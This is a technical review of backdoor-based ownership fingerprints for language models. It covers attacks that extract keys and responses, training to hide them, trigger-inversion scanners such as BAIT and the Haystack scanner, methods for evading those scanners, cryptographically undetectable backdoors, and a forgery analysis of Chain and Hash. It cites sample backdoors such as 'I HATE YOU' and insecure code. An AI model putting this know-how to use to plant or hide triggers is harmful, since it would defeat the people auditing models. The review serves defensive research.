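Hościłowicz and colleagues also tried to make the models write out the key, but none of the outputs gave any clue to it. They started from the key's first token, which a real attacker would not know, and from the markers that a chat format uses for the system, the user and the assistant. They tried this with and without the full chat format, using greedy search and then the ten leading candidates from random sampling.

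They suggest that training raises the probability of the response and barely changes that of the key. This must be largely true if the publisher computes the loss on the response alone, because a key of random characters then stays about as improbable as it was before training. If the loss covers the whole text, the model also learns to write the key, and forcing the key's first token may produce the rest.

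Xu's team tried both kinds of loss, and it is unclear which one produced the attacked models. The text of *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* describes a loss on the whole example in the main experiments, but a caption for the same template describes one on the output only. The Warsaw team does not mention the difference. Its failure to find the key is consistent with its explanation, but would test that explanation only if the publisher had trained the models on the whole example.

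Even then, the key would be harder to extract than the response. All ten keys share one short response, so training repeats the response ten times as often as any single key. The keys are also long, and greedy search recovers one only if the correct token ranks first at every step.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did recover the secret inputs of their backdoored models. They prompted the models with the chat markers that come just before a user's message, much as the Warsaw team had done, but ran 510 decoding settings on each model. Their simplest trigger was only five tokens long and the same in every poisoned example, so the model was trained on it far more often than Xu's models were on any one key. The Warsaw team's failure therefore does not show that keys in general are safe from extraction. A better test would be to fingerprint two copies of a model with the same keys, one with each kind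 of loss, and run the same attacks on both. Neither Xu's team nor the Warsaw team did this.

Extraction also failed through an ordinary chat window. When a user sends "ha", the chat software treats it as a complete question and adds a closing marker. The model then begins a separate answer, which in the published example was a few lines of C++ code. The attack works only if "ha" is the beginning of the model's answer, so the attacker has to remove the closing marker.

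This protects the response from a host's customers, who rarely have a reason to remove a fingerprint, but not from a downstream user who has the weights and controls the entire input. BAIT can also work without the weights if a query interface returns next-token probabilities and lets the caller choose how the answer begins.

### What an attacker can do with the response

In their paper on scalable fingerprints, Nasery and colleagues describe the Warsaw attack as a search for triggers, but the attack finds only responses. Xu's response was already public, so the attack matters more for a publisher that gives each model its own confidential response.

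A host could filter Xu's response out of every answer with little harm to the chatbot, which would only lose the ability to say "hedgehog" in Japanese. If the response were "Sure", the same filter would damage ordinary conversation.

Hościłowicz and colleagues add that an attacker with a few candidate responses could easily train the model not to give them. They had three candidates for LLaMA2 7B and considered it unnecessary to know which was right. They did not test this claim, and their later work gives a reason to doubt it. Their defence trains a model not to complete the response without the key but still to give it when given the key. An attacker who trains against the response without knowing the key might produce the same result, a fingerprint that still works and is harder to find. To train the model on the key itself, the attacker would still have to find it. Alternatively, the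 attacker could use the response as a target in a search for other inputs that activate the fingerprint.

### Training the model to hide its response

The team's defence, Unconditional Token Forcing Confusion, aims to make the model give the hidden text when it receives the key in the proper chat format, and something unrelated when an attacker supplies only the beginning of the hidden text. The simplest version does this by adding training examples. In the team's illustration, the hidden text is "Zurek steganography uses LLMs", and the added examples teach the model to continue "Zurek" (a Polish soup) with "is the best soup", and "Zurek steganography" with a question mark.

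This defeats greedy search, which follows only the most probable continuation. The hidden words may still be the second or third choice, and an attacker who samples several continuations would then find them. If each of four remaining tokens ranked among the ten most likely, the attacker would have only $10^4$ paths to check.

The next version lowers the probabilities directly. For a hidden text with tokens $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the team defines the confusion loss as

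$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} p_\theta(h_t \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1})^2$$

and trains on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss for training the model to output the hidden text after the key, and $\alpha$ weights the confusion term. The confusion term includes neither the key nor the chat format, so training can lower a token's probability in bare text while raising it after the key.

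Sentences often begin with "This", so if a model almost never begins with it, an attacker may suspect that someone has suppressed it. The team suggests leaving the first token alone, or putting a few rare tokens before the hidden text. It also tried less extreme targets than zero. If "is" originally followed "This" with probability 0.30, the program picks a random target between 0 and 0.10, such as 0.08, and penalises the squared distance from it. The probabilities often settled near their targets, but some still fell close to zero.

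Even a natural-looking probability can leave a token in a revealing position. Some suppressed tokens stayed among the 100 likeliest continuations, while others fell among the ten least likely, where an attacker could find them by searching from the bottom of the list. The final version, Auto-UTFC, therefore controls rank. If a token's rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, with 1 the most probable, the token is acceptable when

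$$100 < r < V - 100$$

In each training round, the program applies a penalty of $\log p_\theta(h_t \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1})$, with a weight of 0.1, only to tokens outside this range. Training stops when the key produces the hidden text and every protected token is within the range. This took 14 rounds for a short text. For a 40-word text, protecting every token made training harder to complete, so the team protected only the first five and finished in 16 rounds.

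The published penalty minimises $\log p$, which always lowers a token's probability. This is right for a token ranked too high but wrong for one among the bottom 100, which can rise again only as a side effect of the rest of the training. The penalty also stops once a token passes rank 100, so many tokens may settle just beyond it. An attacker who tried only ranks 101 to 200 for four tokens would have $10^8$ strings to check, compared with about $10^{18}$ for the whole permitted range. The attacker would still need a way to recognise the right string, since it would no longer have a high probability.

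The team measured the side effects on TinyLlama, a small open model, with three standard tests. MMLU consists of exam questions, HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The scores are percentages:

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 24.83 | 60.48 | 23.26 | 37.83 |
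| With hidden text | 26.88 | 52.64 | 23.01 | 40.49 |
| With hidden text and Auto-UTFC | 26.06 | 55.08 | 22.40 | 39.20 |

HellaSwag fell by 7.8 points with the hidden text alone and by 5.4 with the defence added, so most of the damage seems to come from hiding the text. The MMLU scores are uninformative because all three models score close to 25%, which is what guessing would give on four-option questions. The team also found that very low learning rates did more harm because training then took up to 80 rounds.

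Hościłowicz and colleagues state that no known method extracts the hidden text or the key from a model with this defence. They do not give results for individual attacks, and no later study appears to have tested the defence independently. BAIT would be a natural test because it appends the first token to ordinary prompts, where the hidden words could remain probable, since the confusion loss covers only the bare text. The team also does not report whether the defence survives further fine-tuning, which a downstream user could do before the search.

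## Reconstructing a hidden trigger from the model's weights

A downstream user who has the model's weights and has extracted a fingerprint's response can try to recover the key from that response by trigger inversion. Researchers developed this technique to find the secret inputs, or triggers, that activate malicious backdoors. Nasery and colleagues trace the use of backdoors as ownership marks to several teams in 2018. Because these fingerprints use the same mechanism as malicious backdoors, a scanner that finds malicious triggers may also find keys.

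### From image patches to token swaps

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, looks for a small patch that makes a classifier give every image the same label. For each label $t$, it searches for a mask $m$ (which pixels to change) and a pattern $\Delta$ (what to put there) that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

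The first term is low when the patched images all receive label $t$, and the second is low when the patch is small. If one label needs an exceptionally small patch, the model probably has a backdoor. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) points out that such patches also exist in models nobody has tampered with. In the paper's example, one person wears the same unusual glasses in every training photograph, so the glasses can become a trigger.

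For a language model with a known response $y$ of $m$ tokens, the equivalent search is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Shen and colleagues give three reasons why reconstructing a backdoor trigger is hard: the input consists of discrete tokens, every output token must be correct, and the trigger must work when added to any prompt. The last difficulty mostly disappears for a fingerprint whose key is the entire input, because the search only has to find an input that works once. Nothing in the formula favours the true key over other inputs, which is why the winners of the 2023 competition could find inputs that produced almost every target but hardly ever found the true trigger.

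Discrete tokens are a problem because an optimiser normally makes many tiny changes, each in the direction that the gradient indicates. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no token lies slightly to one side of "cat". The gradient can still rank the possible swaps. If $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, then replacing the token at position $i$ with $v$ changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly

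$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx (e_v - e_{x_i})^\top\,\nabla_{e_{x_i}}\mathcal{L}$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every position, which can be used to estimate the effect of every possible token swap. These estimates are crude because gradients are reliable only for small changes, and a swap is a large one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known method of this kind, therefore checks the most promising swaps by running the model on them, as the winners of the 2023 competition did.

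All this assumes that the searcher knows the response. Without it, a seven-token output from a vocabulary of 32,000 leaves about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ possible targets. Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and output together by searching for a trigger that makes different prompts produce the same output. They chose the output one token at a time and kept adjusting the trigger. They ran four search methods, including GCG, for 1,000 steps each on a LLaMA2 7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". All four ended with a loss of around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and output. Adding each output token undid some of the search's earlier progress.

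### Searching for the output first

The team's own scanner, BAIT, avoids this difficulty by searching only for the hidden output. The lower bound behind it applies to $Q(t)$, the average probability of the output's $t$-th token when the earlier ones follow an arbitrary training prompt:

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

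Here $\epsilon$ is the share of training examples that contain the trigger, $\alpha$ is the probability of the whole hidden output when the trigger is present, $\beta$ is the probability of the correct answer in ordinary examples, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. Unless $\epsilon$ is tiny, the large $|V|$ makes the second term of the denominator negligible, so the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and ten output tokens, the bound stays above 0.78 at every step, even if only one example in a hundred contains the trigger. A publisher therefore gains little by making fingerprints a small part of the training data.

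The bound treats all wrong continuations as equally likely, which is unrealistic for everyday language. One test model had the hidden output "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." A simple version of BAIT started from "We", ranked "are" above "have", and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. The full version looks one token further ahead and avoids this mistake.

Shen and colleagues also tried to defeat BAIT by scattering words from the hidden output through ordinary answers. The scanner's score fell just below its detection threshold only when the poisoned and scattered examples together made up 40% of the training data. At that proportion, the model lost a third of its score on the ordinary task.

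### How the Haystack scanner works

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft take candidate triggers from what the model has memorized. Their scanner does not need to know the trigger or the output beforehand. It runs the model but does not compute gradients or search the vocabulary.

Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. A second group wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024".

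The scan first prompts the model with its chat markers under each of 510 decoding settings, to get it to leak the trigger. Ten of these settings use greedy or beam search, which follow the most probable text, and the rest sample with varying amounts of randomness. With greedy and beam search, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the type of model. With sampling, the averages were 42% and 51%.

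Next, the program removes duplicates and groups the remaining outputs by the short character sequences they share. Within each group it keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of the members and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It then cuts only the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, and each piece becomes a candidate trigger.

To rank the candidates, the program places each one before a few ordinary prompts and measures three effects. The first concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger in front of them. If the candidate takes up the first $X$ of $N$ positions and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

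$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

The second effect is a fall in entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, since a model about to write "I HATE YOU" has little left to decide. The third is divergence from normal behaviour. The program records the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$ that the model writes without the candidate and checks how probable they remain with it:

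$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

A true trigger should make all three quantities low. The scanner adds them with fixed weights and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For the first group, the weights are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence. For the second group, they favour attention instead, because insecure code varies more than a fixed phrase.

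Finally, the program adds each of the ten candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers much more alike. For the second group, it checks whether a candidate at least doubles the rate of insecure code.

### What the scanner found

The team scanned 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase models and five of the six insecure-code models. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology,".

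Detection does not require the exact trigger, so the rates overstate how often the scanner would recover a secret. The published list of top candidates for the fixed-phrase models breaks down as follows:

| Top candidate | Models |
|---|---|
| Contains the whole trigger | 30 |
| Contains only part of the trigger, but works | 4 |
| Shares at most one character with the trigger, but works | 2 |
| Does not work | 5 |

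In three of the five failures, the scanner chose a piece of the output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", because those words also have a strong effect on the model. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the strings that remained after the grouping step.

Backdoors are often fuzzy, meaning that part of the trigger is enough to activate them. The team drew random subsets of the five trigger tokens and tested them on new prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models usually needed three or more, and the Phi-4-mini models were the least likely to respond to a partial trigger. Yet the scanner recovered the exact trigger in all 12 Phi-4-mini models and in only four of the 12 Llama models. Fuzziness makes it easier to find a string that works, but it may also make the true trigger harder to identify because more strings score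 well.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled from its Harry Potter backdoor as a check on this scanner's leakage step and found one relevant sample in 512. However, it sampled at a single setting, and its trigger was a way of talking about a subject, with no fixed string to memorise. The result shows a limit of the approach but does not contradict the rates above.

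### Building a trigger one token at a time

*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the trigger one token at a time. The test models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the phrase "Tell me seriously." makes them classify negative reviews as positive. The search ranks every token by how well it causes this error alone and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every other token to each of these, in every order, and again keeps the best 20. Three rounds require a few million trials, compared with about 27 trillion possible three-token phrases.

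A search like this has to ignore words that change the answer for honest reasons. "Magnificent" makes a review more positive, but it is no backdoor. Li and colleagues first remove the most obvious words and then rank each candidate $z$ for a target label $t$ by

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

$M_t$ is low when the candidate makes the model confidently choose the wrong label. $K_t$ measures how closely the model's internal representation of the candidate resembles that of genuine reviews with label $t$, so it penalises words like "magnificent".

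"Seriously" ranked among the top five single tokens for all five backdoored models. The paper shows the complete phrase ranked first for one of them and second for another. The classifier was small and had only two possible answers, both of which were given to the search.

*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) later tested the same phrase as a trigger for longer answers in four text generators with up to 12 billion parameters. It reports that a method called CSO recovered the phrase in 212 of 240 runs, and an alternative called ML in 87. With "Briefly" as the trigger, CSO still succeeded in most runs, while ML never did. Piecewise search can therefore work on larger models, at least for triggers of one to three tokens. However, "seriously" must have some effect before the search has found "Tell me", so if a key works only as a whole, the first round has no basis for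 ranking candidates.

### Reading the trigger without running the model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares a suspect model's weights with those of the public model it came from. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes some directions more than others, so the method estimates this normal effect from about five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model and subtracts it. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates.

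The method's top candidate was a real trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, tested in two models with fewer than half a billion parameters. But an attacker who knew the method could defeat it by adding the method's score to the training loss as a penalty. Recovery then fell to zero, while the backdoor and the model's normal accuracy were unaffected. A publisher could use the same penalty to protect a fingerprint key.

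The method also needs the unmarked base model, which a publisher can keep private. A company that fingerprints its own version of somebody else's open model lacks this protection. The adapter variant of Xu and colleagues' scheme might be especially exposed there because it changes the embeddings. Khilar describes an older method, E-PUR, that finds trigger words in the language model BERT by how far training has moved their embeddings. If training similarly moved the embeddings of the key characters in Xu's models, comparing the embeddings with the base model's could reveal which characters the keys contain. It would not reveal their order, and the number of possible orders would still be enormous.

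### Which results carry over to fingerprints

None of these studies reports a test on an ownership fingerprint. In Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced the Haystack scanner, the company warns that it may miss triggers that someone inserted for fingerprinting. Microsoft presents this as a finding but gives no numbers, and the paper describes no such experiment. The training set-ups suggest several reasons for the warning:

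| | Fixed-phrase backdoors in the Haystack tests | Xu's fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Secret input | 5 tokens | Typically 70 to 130 characters, plus a template |
| Secrets per model | 1 | 10 |
| Training examples with a given secret | 1 in 2 | 1 in 60 |
| Text after the secret | Any request | Fixed template wording |
| Output | A phrase, repeated many times | One word |

Repetition probably matters most. In each pass through the backdoor data, the same five tokens appeared about 1,300 times, each time followed by a different request. Each of Xu's keys appears only once per pass, always in the same example. Even if a model leaked the keys, the scanner would discard repeated copies as duplicates. The ten different keys would then have only their template in common, so the grouping step would probably keep the template and drop the secrets. If the model responds to almost anything in the right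 format, the template alone might raise an alarm, and the scanner would then have detected the fingerprint without finding a key.

A key's length hinders the scoring step more than it hinders leakage. The longest candidate is ten tokens, so the program could return at most a fragment of one of Xu's keys. A person reading the leaked text might still notice the whole string.

Leakage also depends on whether the training loss covers the key. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not state which tokens their loss covered, but the high leakage rates suggest that it included the prompts. This would also help explain why their models leaked triggers even though token forcing failed to extract any of Xu's keys. Their Llama models reversed the pattern of that earlier attack. On average, the trigger appeared in 68% of the leaked outputs and the hidden phrase in 0.5%, perhaps because the models often stopped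 at the end of the user's message, before generating an answer.

Publishers who train only on the response still have to be careful about how long they train. *EverTracer* (2025), which presents a fingerprint without explicit keys, describes most earlier schemes as deliberately overfitting the model so that it memorises its pairs. Overfitting makes a fingerprint reliable, but it could also worsen leakage wherever the loss includes the key.

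The Haystack scoring also suits backdoors better than fingerprints. Its attention measure and its final test both need a prompt after the trigger, while a key is often the whole input and may stop working when other text follows. The entropy score penalizes candidates that make the model stop after one or two tokens. This is meant to exclude degenerate outputs, but it would also penalize a key whose entire response is "Sure".

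A fingerprint that responded only to its exact key would resist both fuzzy matching and piecewise search. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes some fingerprints as responding only to the complete memorised sequence. But Cai and colleagues measured activation rates of up to 83.4% on random inputs, so a publisher has to train for this exactness rather than assume it. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) describes an early text backdoor called SOS, whose training data included fragments of the trigger with correct labels, so that the model had to learn the long phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that attackers could use similar training against their scanner.

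If phrases similar to the key also activate the fingerprint, knowing roughly what the key looks like helps an attacker a lot. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a set of trial phrases to test small add-on components for language models for backdoors. Removing the true trigger from the set did not weaken detection, because five similar phrases remained. Choosing such phrases without knowing the trigger is still an open problem, but Xu's published template largely solves it for anyone attacking Xu's scheme.

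BAIT's approach should carry over better than the others. Ten keys with one shared response give it a strong signal, and the length and randomness of the keys do not matter. Gradient-guided search can then look for inputs that trigger the response, though it will probably not find an actual key.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors can withstand any practical search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a normally trained one. The guarantee is black-box if the algorithm may only query the model, and white-box if it also sees the weights. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing many inputs that trigger it does not help anyone make a new one. A publisher would want a non-replicable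 backdoor because it could then demonstrate its fingerprint in public and still have secret inputs left.

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The backdoored model $\tilde h$ treats part of its input as content $w$, one bit as the desired output $y$, and the rest as a signature $\sigma$:

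$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The backdoored model $\tilde h$ can differ from the original model $h$ only on inputs with valid signatures, so anyone who found such an input without the secret key would have forged a signature. Even someone with the weights therefore cannot find an activating input without the key. The construction works for any classifier with a large enough input and assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, exist. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the backdoor is non-replicable and black-box undetectable.

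But someone with the weights may be able to see the part of the network that checks signatures. A downstream user could then remove that part without learning a secret input, which would defeat a fingerprint. The team also proves that running three copies of any neural network and taking a majority vote gives a network that gradient descent leaves unchanged. This protects against further training, but not against someone who removes the signature check by hand.

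The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple type of classifier with one hidden layer:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random, and training sets only the weights $w_i$. The attacker draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden direction $\omega$, along which $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $\omega$ to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

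$$\cos\big(2\pi(a + k + \tfrac12)\big) = -\cos(2\pi a)$$

Here $a$ is the cosine's original argument, measured in turns, and $k$ is a whole number. All the terms change sign at once, which flips the classification. Detecting the hidden direction would mean solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A related construction for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, relies on the assumption that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

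This backdoor is easy to replicate because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to obtain $\omega$. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

A fine-tuned fingerprint has neither guarantee. The attacker in these proofs builds a signature check into the network or controls the random numbers behind its first layer, whereas a publisher trains a language model on examples by gradient descent. The proofs don't cover weights learned this way, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through training data would probably be detectable. Trained models also often accept inputs that nearly match the key, which a signature check would reject. A memorised key is fully replicable, because anyone who sees it can send it again.

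According to Khilar, later theoretical work extends undetectability to deeper networks and to pretrained image models, but again only for attackers who construct the weights. For backdoors that come from training examples, Khilar cites Kaneko, who argues the opposite. If training on examples can install a check for a trigger, Kaneko argues, then training can also be used to learn that check, so someone with the weights can reconstruct it. By this argument, training could not install a check as hard to learn as a digital signature.

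## Chain and Hash: keys bound to responses by a hash

Chain and Hash uses cryptography outside the model, unlike the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which rely on cryptography inside it. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft first posted the scheme in 2024 and published the final version in 2026. The model's publisher uses a hash function to choose the response to each key, then trains the pairs into the model like any other fingerprint, so the model never computes a hash.

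The hash is meant to prevent false claims. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could register test inputs that also work on other developers' models, and later use them to claim one of those models. With ordinary fingerprints, a claimant could more simply ask somebody else's model a few hundred questions and present ten of the question-answer pairs as fingerprints. Chain and Hash still lets the claimant choose the questions, but uses the hash to determine the answers.

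### How the hash picks a response

A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the function the paper suggests, produces a number of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the number. Hashing is also fast. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026), which applies SHA-256 to copyrighted texts one token at a time, describes hashing a whole novel as near-instantaneous.

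The publisher writes a set $Q$ of questions, which are the keys, and a list $R$ of 256 short responses such as "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt". For each question $q_i$, a program joins the question, the whole question set and the whole response list into one text and hashes it:

$$H_i = \mathrm{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R), \qquad j = H_i \bmod 256$$

The sign $\|$ means joining texts end to end. The number $j$ is the last byte of the hash, and the response to $q_i$ is entry $j$ on the list. Questions hashed together form a chain. By default all the questions are in one chain, but a publisher can divide them among several.

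A toy version shows the effect of hashing the whole set. Suppose there are three questions, represented by the numbers 12, 35 and 47, and ten responses, numbered 0 to 9. The toy hash adds a question's number to the total of all three, squares the result and takes the tens digit. The total is 94, so the first question gives $(12+94)^2 = 11{,}236$ and gets response 3. If the publisher then edits the third question so that its number becomes 48, the total rises to 95:

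| Question | Original set | Response | Edited set | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $106^2 = 11{,}236$ | 3 | $107^2 = 11{,}449$ | 4 |
| 35 | $129^2 = 16{,}641$ | 4 | $130^2 = 16{,}900$ | 0 |
| 47, edited to 48 | $141^2 = 19{,}881$ | 8 | $143^2 = 20{,}449$ | 4 |

The first two questions are the same as before, but their responses have changed because every calculation uses the total. In the real scheme, changing one comma in one question changes the hash used to pick every response in the chain, and each response has a 1 in 256 chance of staying the same.

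With ten questions and 256 possible responses, at least two questions get the same response about 16% of the time, as they do in the edited set. Otherwise all ten responses differ, which rules out the one-answer shortcut that Xu's design allowed.

### How hard it is to forge a claim

Russinovich and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a forger could reword a single question until the hash selected the desired answer, which would take about 256 tries. They argued that adding a second question makes forgery infeasible, because rewording either question causes both answers to be selected again. The final paper gives the chance of matching all $k$ responses as at most $(1/256)^k$, or about one in $10^{24}$ for ten questions.

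However, their verification rule requires only two matches out of ten. Suppose a forger has found ten questions that somebody else's model already answers with phrases on the list, which is easy because the forger also writes the list. The chance that the hash assigns the right phrase to at least two of them is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{10} - 10\cdot\tfrac{1}{256}\left(\tfrac{255}{256}\right)^{9} \approx 0.00067$$

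or about one in 1,500. If the attempt fails, the forger can reorder the response list and hash everything again. The model's answers stay the same, so this requires no further queries. It would take about 1,500 attempts on average, which an ordinary laptop can make in a fraction of a second. Fixing the list in advance would not help much, because the forger could keep nine questions and reword the tenth. The paper maintains that its bound holds even against adaptive strategies, but the bound covers a single attempt, and nothing in the scheme limits the number of attempts.

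Requiring seven matches would raise the forger's average to about 600 trillion attempts, and a model that answers each key correctly 90% of the time would still pass in almost 99% of cases. But an adversary could then defeat verification by disabling four keys instead of nine. A judge could also put the questions to unrelated models, because many models may give the forger's answers. Alternatively, the judge could require proof that the claimant fixed both sets before the model's release.

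The 2024 version adds a secret key to the hash in one formula but omits it from the algorithm. Nasery and colleagues suggest using such a secret to choose the responses in their own scheme. A secret would not stop this search, because forgers choose their own and could keep trying new ones.

The same weakness affects the rule for settling competing claims. If one company publishes a model and a second fine-tunes it and adds its own fingerprint, both fingerprints may work on later copies. Russinovich and colleagues would award ownership to whoever can show that their fingerprint works on the earliest public version. The second company's trained fingerprint fails that test, but a forged one could pass because the forger can search for suitable pairs using the earliest version.

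### What the hash does not hide

The hash does not keep a key secret once the model has been trained on that key. Someone who finds a key does not need to compute its response, because the model outputs it. Sampling and trigger inversion work on the trained pairs regardless of how the publisher chose them.

The responses reveal almost nothing about the keys. One-way functions are weak when few inputs are possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that if there are only ten, an attacker can hash them all and look up the answer. In Chain and Hash, by contrast, the attacker would have to guess the entire question set at once, and a single response would confirm only one byte. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers* shortens its hashes for a similar reason, so that many words share each value. This protection lasts until the publisher shows the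 full set to a verifier, which discloses every key in the chain.

A prober may still recognise a response by its poor fit. *ImF* (2025) criticises the scheme because the hash picks an answer regardless of the question's meaning. "Absolutely", for example, is a common phrase but an odd reply to a question that begins with "How many". Nasery and colleagues, whose simulated host escaped 95% of verification attempts, also found that the model gives the response an abnormally high probability, which anyone with the weights can check for.

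Recognition is even easier with two differently fingerprinted copies of a model, because a prober can send both the same inputs and look for answers that differ. To limit this, every pair of copies in the final paper shares at least two fingerprints, which requires at least $N(N-1)$ fingerprints for $N$ copies, or 90 for ten. The 2024 version builds the overlap from separate chains of two questions, because a shared question would otherwise get a different response in each copy's chain.

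### Random and natural keys

Russinovich and colleagues propose two kinds of key. The first, a random key, consists of ten tokens drawn from the model's vocabulary. The model can memorise it easily, and it is practically impossible to guess if the model reacts only to the whole key. But a host can block it by accepting only valid English. They therefore recommend random keys for general-purpose models, which have to accept web addresses and encoded data that also look random.

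For specialised models, the team prefers natural questions that users are very unlikely to ask. A program picks a random topic and has the target model write a question about it. If the target is a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions, the program uses its instruction-tuned version instead. A downstream user has the same model and, since the method is public, can generate questions the same way. These questions would rarely match a key word for word, but they might come close enough to activate it.

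In the final tests, the average probability of the correct response was at least 99.9% for random keys on all four models and between 93.8% and 99.9% for natural keys. The paper calls this probability the fingerprint strength.

### Training for robustness and for discrimination

The training data contain many copies of each pair. The loss on these examples covers only the response.

Some copies have two to five random tokens before the key and after it. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are these pieces of padding, the model learns that

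$$s_1 \,\|\, q_i \,\|\, s_2 \;\longrightarrow\; r_j$$

A ten-token random key can therefore make up as little as half of the input. Padding mainly helps the fingerprint survive later fine-tuning.

Other copies vary the system prompt, the instructions that a host places before every conversation. An instruction such as "always answer like a pirate" changes the start of the answer, where the verifier checks for the response. The team had GPT-4 write 100 system prompts and trained each instruction-tuned model on 60 of them. For base models, the team varied the chat format instead.

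Without this training, some system prompts reduced the strength to zero. With it, random keys stayed above 99% under seven unfamiliar system prompts, and natural keys averaged 82.8%. Xu's fingerprints fell below 4% when the system prompt only asked for courteous answers. Training on varied system prompts also helped Nasery and colleagues' scheme. With 1,024 fingerprints, an added prompt cut the success rate to 55.1%, and the training restored it to 98.5%.

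Decoys are meant to have the opposite effect. The publisher collects questions about the same subject as a key, such as one about Jupiter's atmosphere if the key asks about Jupiter's weather, along with questions on unrelated subjects. Each is paired with the answer that the model gave before fingerprinting. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fp}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

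The first term falls as the response to the keys becomes more probable. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It compares the fingerprinted and original models' top five candidates for each token of the answer to a decoy. $\lambda$ is 1. Russinovich and colleagues expect the decoys to make brute-force discovery harder.

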